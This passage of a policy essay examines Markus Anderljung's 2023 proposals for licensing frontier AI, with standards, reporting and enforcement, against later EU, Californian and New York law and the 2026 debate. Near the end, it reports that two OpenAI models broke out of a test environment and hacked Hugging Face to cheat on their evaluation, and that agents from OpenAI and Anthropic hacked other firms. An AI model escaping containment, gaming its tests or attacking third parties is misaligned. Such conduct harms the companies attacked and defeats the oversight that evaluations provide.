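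New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026. The bill the legislature first passed covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final version adopts California's definition of a covered model and much of its text.

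New York will require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents and file disclosures with the state (Davis Polk, 2026). It also went beyond California in a way that matters for Anderljung's account of standards, by giving a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The state can therefore add detail without passing a new law.

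The table compares the main elements of the proposal with the law as of December 2026. It uses California for state law because New York's act is not yet in force.

| Proposed element | EU | US federal | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed standards | Code of Practice, until European standards replace it | Voluntary guidance | Companies describe how they use existing standards |
| Risk assessment before release | Required | Not required | Companies publish their method and a summary |
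| Outside scrutiny | In the Code, with exceptions | Voluntary | Companies disclose any they use |
| Release depends on assessed risk | In the Code; companies set the limits | Not required | Companies describe their own policy |
| Monitoring and incident reports | Required | Not required | Incident reports required |
| Advance notice of new models | Within two weeks of expecting to cross the threshold | Required until January 2025 | Not required |
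| Whistleblower protection | General EU law and a reporting channel | No law specific to AI | Some employees |

### Whether EU rules spread

In 2023, Anderljung said EU requirements for AI would "probably" end up applying worldwide. He compared this to the "California effect", in which manufacturers built all their cars to California's strict emissions limits because that was easier than running two production lines. Scholars call the European version the "Brussels effect", and Anderljung had written a report on it with Charlotte Siegmann. He expected something similar for AI because a frontier model costs so much to train that a company would rather build one and sell it everywhere.

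He thought the effect would depend on which models a law covered. If it covered only models trained in a particular country, companies could train them elsewhere. If it covered models offered in a market as large as the EU's, few companies would leave that market to avoid it. The AI Act takes this second approach, which he preferred. The European Commission explains that the Act's rules apply to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever that company is based.

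Anderljung made an exception for requirements that a company can meet with a little extra training at the end, which he put at tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. Much of the Code falls under this exception. A company could apply many of the safeguards the Code lists only to European users, such as filtering a model's outputs or training it to refuse certain requests. Other requirements are harder to limit to Europe, because the results of a dangerous-capability test apply wherever the model is used, and protecting the weights in Europe achieves little if someone can steal them in California.

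It is hard to tell how far the Code has changed what its signatories do outside Europe. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own safety frameworks before the Code existed, so a company that follows one policy worldwide may be doing what it would have done anyway. Some of the benefit also stays in Europe by design, because companies send their full reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only when doing so helps to assess or reduce the risk.

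California's law had the clearest influence on other governments' laws. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that Hochul said New York's act built on "California's recently adopted framework". Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

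SB 53 resembles the EU Code, especially in its published frameworks and incident reports, but Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credits a group of experts whom Newsom had convened. Wiener announced those provisions on 9 July 2025, the day before the Commission published the final Code, though drafts had been public for months. The forecast that EU rules would spread therefore remains unproven. People who worked on both the Code and California's policy may instead have carried ideas between them. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the Californian experts' report, was also a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code. Marta Ziosi, another vice-chair, later co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should put SB 53 into practice.

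## Licences and enforcement: the proposal, the objections and the law since

Standards set out what a company should do, and reporting shows the government what it is doing, but neither stops a company that ignores the rules. Anderljung expected competition to discourage developers from acting responsibly, so the third part of his proposal was enforcement. In most industries, a regulator punishes companies after they break a rule. Anderljung and colleagues described how this could work for frontier AI: a regulator could publish offenders' names, fine them or bar them from the market. They had the harshest penalties in mind for a company that ignored repeated instructions to stop releasing models that helped criminals do billions of dollars of damage. Under a licensing system, by contrast, a company needs permission before it acts.

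### The three licences

Anderljung told 80,000 Hours that his favourite regime would require a licence to be a frontier developer and another for each release of a frontier model. He would "probably" also require one for each new training run. By his count, companies released fewer than a dozen such models a year, so the regulator would have had few releases to review.

The release licence resembles the approval a drug needs before a company can sell it. The reason for requiring a licence earlier is that a model can do harm before its release. Thieves might steal it, and the developer may already be using it internally or giving it to paid testers. US law similarly regulates some other dangerous research. Builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate to test them, and most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections.

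Anderljung modelled the application on the Federal Aviation Administration's process for deciding whether a new aircraft may carry passengers. The company would submit documents showing that it had met every requirement, including its risk assessment and its tests for dangerous capabilities. The regulator could then consult experts, send in independent people to check, or hand the decision to a committee. To get a developer's licence, a company might also have to protect its models against theft and keep a register of safety incidents.

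Oversight would continue after the licence was granted. Bank regulators can demand almost any document, and since the financial crisis some have placed their own staff inside the largest banks, where they sit in on certain meetings. Anderljung could imagine something similar at AI companies. He knew this would sound extreme to anyone who thought of AI as ordinary software, but he considered releasing a frontier model a bigger decision than connecting a power plant to the grid, and people already accept that a power plant needs approval.

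He also mentioned limiting how much larger each model could be than the last. A developer should perhaps not jump to 100 or 1,000 times the compute, because nobody would know what to expect. Rodriguez suggested a yearly allowance. Anderljung preferred to let a developer train a model some multiple larger than one it had already shown to be safe enough. If the multiple were ten, a developer that had shown a 10^25 FLOP model to be safe enough could train one of 10^26 FLOP, but would have to show the same for that model before training one of 10^27. Like a compute threshold, such a limit would miss progress from better algorithms.

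### Finding unlicensed training

Anderljung was not very worried about the well-known companies, which were few and probably wanted to obey the law. He thought it would be harder to catch somebody training a frontier model without a licence, and suggested combining several methods.

Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could require customers who use more than a certain amount of it to show a licence or show that their work does not need one. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule, under which American cloud companies would verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models. Such checks miss developers that own their data centres, and they become less effective each year as the compute needed for a given capability falls.

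A regulator could also find unlicensed models by asking businesses which AI models they use. This might expose a company that sells an unlicensed model, but not one that keeps the model for its own use.

The third method was a watermark. A licensed developer would repeat an odd sentence, such as "Markus Anderljung is a leprechaun from Wales", many times in its training data. An inspector who found an unfamiliar model could type the first few words, and if the model completed the sentence, it was probably licensed. A model without the watermark would deserve a closer look. But the method is easy to defeat. Further training might erase the sentence from a licensed model, and an unlicensed developer who learned the sentence could add it to its own model.

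### Capture, competition and open-weight models

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. A regulator of frontier AI would need people who understood the technology, and most such people worked for the companies it would regulate. They might recommend requirements that their employers could easily meet but competitors could not. The regulator might also take on the industry's views by hiring from it.

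Anderljung called these real concerns but not "knock-down arguments". He said every regulation creates some barriers, and what matters is whether an industry can bend the rules so far that society would be better off without them. He thought this was rare, because people notice and step in. His example was the US boards that set electricity prices. Some had filled up with people from the industry, and the authorities then changed or dissolved them. He admitted that he did not know the history well. The example shows that people can eventually correct capture, but not how much harm it does in the meantime. As precautions, he wanted outsiders involved in writing the rules and a waiting period for anyone moving between the regulator and the industry.

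He also argued that critics were wrong to assume that a firm asking for regulation wanted to shut out competitors, because he believed some of the companies' leaders were sincerely worried. That may be true, but it only partly answers the objection, since sincere people can also write rules that happen to suit their employer.

A month before the interview, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued against licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argued that the knowledge needed to build frontier models was already widespread and that costs were falling, so a licence could not keep the technology in a few hands for long. They also argued that licensing would concentrate the market, and that if most products relied on the same few models, one flaw could affect all of them. They preferred to strengthen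 defences where attacks happen.

Anderljung also expected capabilities to spread, and he wanted licences mainly to gain time. He and his critics Narayanan and Kapoor disagree about how much time a licence would gain and what its drawbacks would be. The short lag of open-weight models in 2026 supports Narayanan and Kapoor on how much time, although no country had tried a licence that might have lengthened the lag.

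Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, gave feedback on the paper but rejected its main proposal in his essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, whose maker can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it. He argued that demanding such a guarantee during development would in practice stop people from sharing models and leave only a few companies and governments with full access. He wanted governments to regulate harmful uses instead.

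Anderljung and colleagues had suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply. In the interview, Anderljung said a model that added little risk might be fine to publish openly. But he expected most frontier models to need safeguards and monitoring, which developers can't guarantee once people have downloaded the weights. So Howard was right that the proposal would prevent many open releases, though Anderljung thought this was sometimes justified.

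### Timing, liability and a stricter alternative

Rules written too early may be hard to change later. Anderljung worried most about standards that made sense in 2023 but would be too weak for later models. He would have introduced his regime at once if he could. But he said that if he could be sure of getting it either that day or a year later, he might choose the later date, because by then a regulator might be able to name the exact tests to run.

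The EU has since had this kind of trouble with another part of its AI Act, the rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring. Those rules depend on technical standards that were not ready. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes a proposal to delay the rules until the standards were ready. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned.

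Another alternative is liability, which would let people harmed by a model sue its developer. Anderljung liked that many courts would be involved, because an industry can capture one regulator more easily than a whole justice system. He wanted liability as well as regulation but did not think it would "do the job" alone. One difficulty is that a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, offered a partial answer in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that developers would pay for some of the risk before a catastrophe happened. The European Commission proposed special liability rules for AI in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw them.

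Others wanted something much stricter than a licence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued in Time magazine in March 2023 that governments should halt all large training runs indefinitely and worldwide, with no exceptions. He wanted a limit on training compute that would fall as algorithms improved. On this view, Anderljung's regime has a basic flaw, because it relies on tests that a deceptive model might defeat. In response to proposals for a halt, Anderljung said AI would be so useful that stopping it "in its tracks" would be very hard.

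### The EU's enforcement powers

The EU chose supervision over licensing. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies but does not require them to get permission to train or release a model. For the first year, the Commission could do little if a company failed to meet these duties. It gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines only on 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

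The AI Office first demands documents. If those are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under *Article 92*, as published on the European Commission's site, the Commission can request access to the source code. Under *Article 93*, on the same site, it can then ask the company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company may offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. The largest fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion.

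The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models posed systemic risk received extra questions, which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). The Commission asked how developers prevented people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside testers, and how they monitored models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but said they included some of the most advanced developers.

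The timing was partly due to an incident in July, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on their own evaluation. Stan (2026) reported the incident in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* and put the unit that would use the new powers at 36 people. Pour Demain, a think tank cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030.

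On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over actual incidents. By mid-October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other firms, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reached.

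The main difference from a licence is that the AI Act lets a model stay on the market until the Commission has gathered enough evidence to act, whereas a licence makes the company wait until the regulator is satisfied. A unit of only 36 people would therefore delay companies under a licensing system, but under the AI Act it leaves risky models in use for longer. A recall also does little about an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The Hugging Face hack began during testing, the stage that Anderljung wanted his developer and training licences to cover.

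### SB 1047 and the fight over state laws

The paper cites an April 2023 survey in which 70% of the Americans polled supported prior approval for certain AI systems. However, no US government adopted a licensing requirement, and the most ambitious state bill stopped well short of one.

That bill was California's SB 1047, which Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. But developers would have judged that risk themselves, and the state's attorney general could have sued those that judged it badly.

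Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it didn't consider whether a model was used in a risky setting. His doubts about size look better since models below the threshold reached the frontier in 2026. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year after the veto, kept the same compute threshold and left out the audits.

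The House and the president then tried to override state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

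### The 2026 debate

In 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, revived the idea of government permission. He called for a slowdown in September and set out possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

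This is close to what Anderljung described in 2023. The evaluators resemble the bank supervisors he discussed, and a power to block training would work partly like a training licence, although a company could start unless the government objected. The waiting period serves a similar purpose to his limit on jumps in scale, but it depends on a model's capabilities rather than the compute it used, which avoids one weakness of his idea.

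David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, revived the old objection by calling the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). In September, Trump himself called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. By early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the US far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that the US opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

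The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. In early December, the US had no federal law requiring testing or approval before a company released a frontier model.

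### How the companies behaved

Anderljung's "cynical take" was that companies usually "fight tooth and nail" against regulation until they think it is coming, then say they wanted it all along. He also expected some important parts of the industry to ask for rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already done so in May 2023, when he told the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. Anderljung therefore gets little credit for that prediction, but companies' opposition to regulation came later.

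In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. After lawmakers amended it, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", reversing his position of two years earlier. That August the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a new political campaign group that opposed strict AI laws and started with more than $100 million.

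Anderljung was right that much of the industry would resist and that some of its leaders would ask for rules. There is less evidence of the change of heart he described. The best example is in the EU, where most of the leading companies signed the Code of Practice once the Act was law, although Meta refused. In the US, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei's call in September 2026, before the midterms and while the president was calling the danger a hoax. No law was about to pass, so their own forecasts may have mattered more than legislative pressure. Hassabis was reported in October to expect AI with the full range of human abilities within two or three years.

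### Anderljung's later work

Anderljung's publications since the interview have put less weight on licences. In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Jonas Schuett, Anderljung and three colleagues compared broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe, with specific rules, such as a requirement to run a particular test. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. They recommended starting with principles, closely supervising how companies applied them, and quickly building up the regulator's expertise. The rules could become more specific as knowledge improved. Licensing is not among their main recommendations, though a regulator could combine it with either principles or specific rules.

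This was a change of emphasis from the interview, where Anderljung worried that vague requirements would give companies too much leeway. The 2024 paper proposed accepting vague requirements for a time and relying on an expert regulator to limit the damage, which makes the size of the EU's unit more important. The Code of Practice takes much the same approach by letting companies set their own risk limits.

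Another 2024 paper, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Jamie Bernardi, Anderljung and colleagues, discussed the defences that licences were meant to allow time for. It argued that controlling which systems people build becomes less feasible as more developers become capable of building them, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. It concluded that governments should prepare society for capabilities that will spread anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar argument against licences in 2023, but Bernardi and colleagues presented adaptation as an addition to controls on developers, not a replacement.
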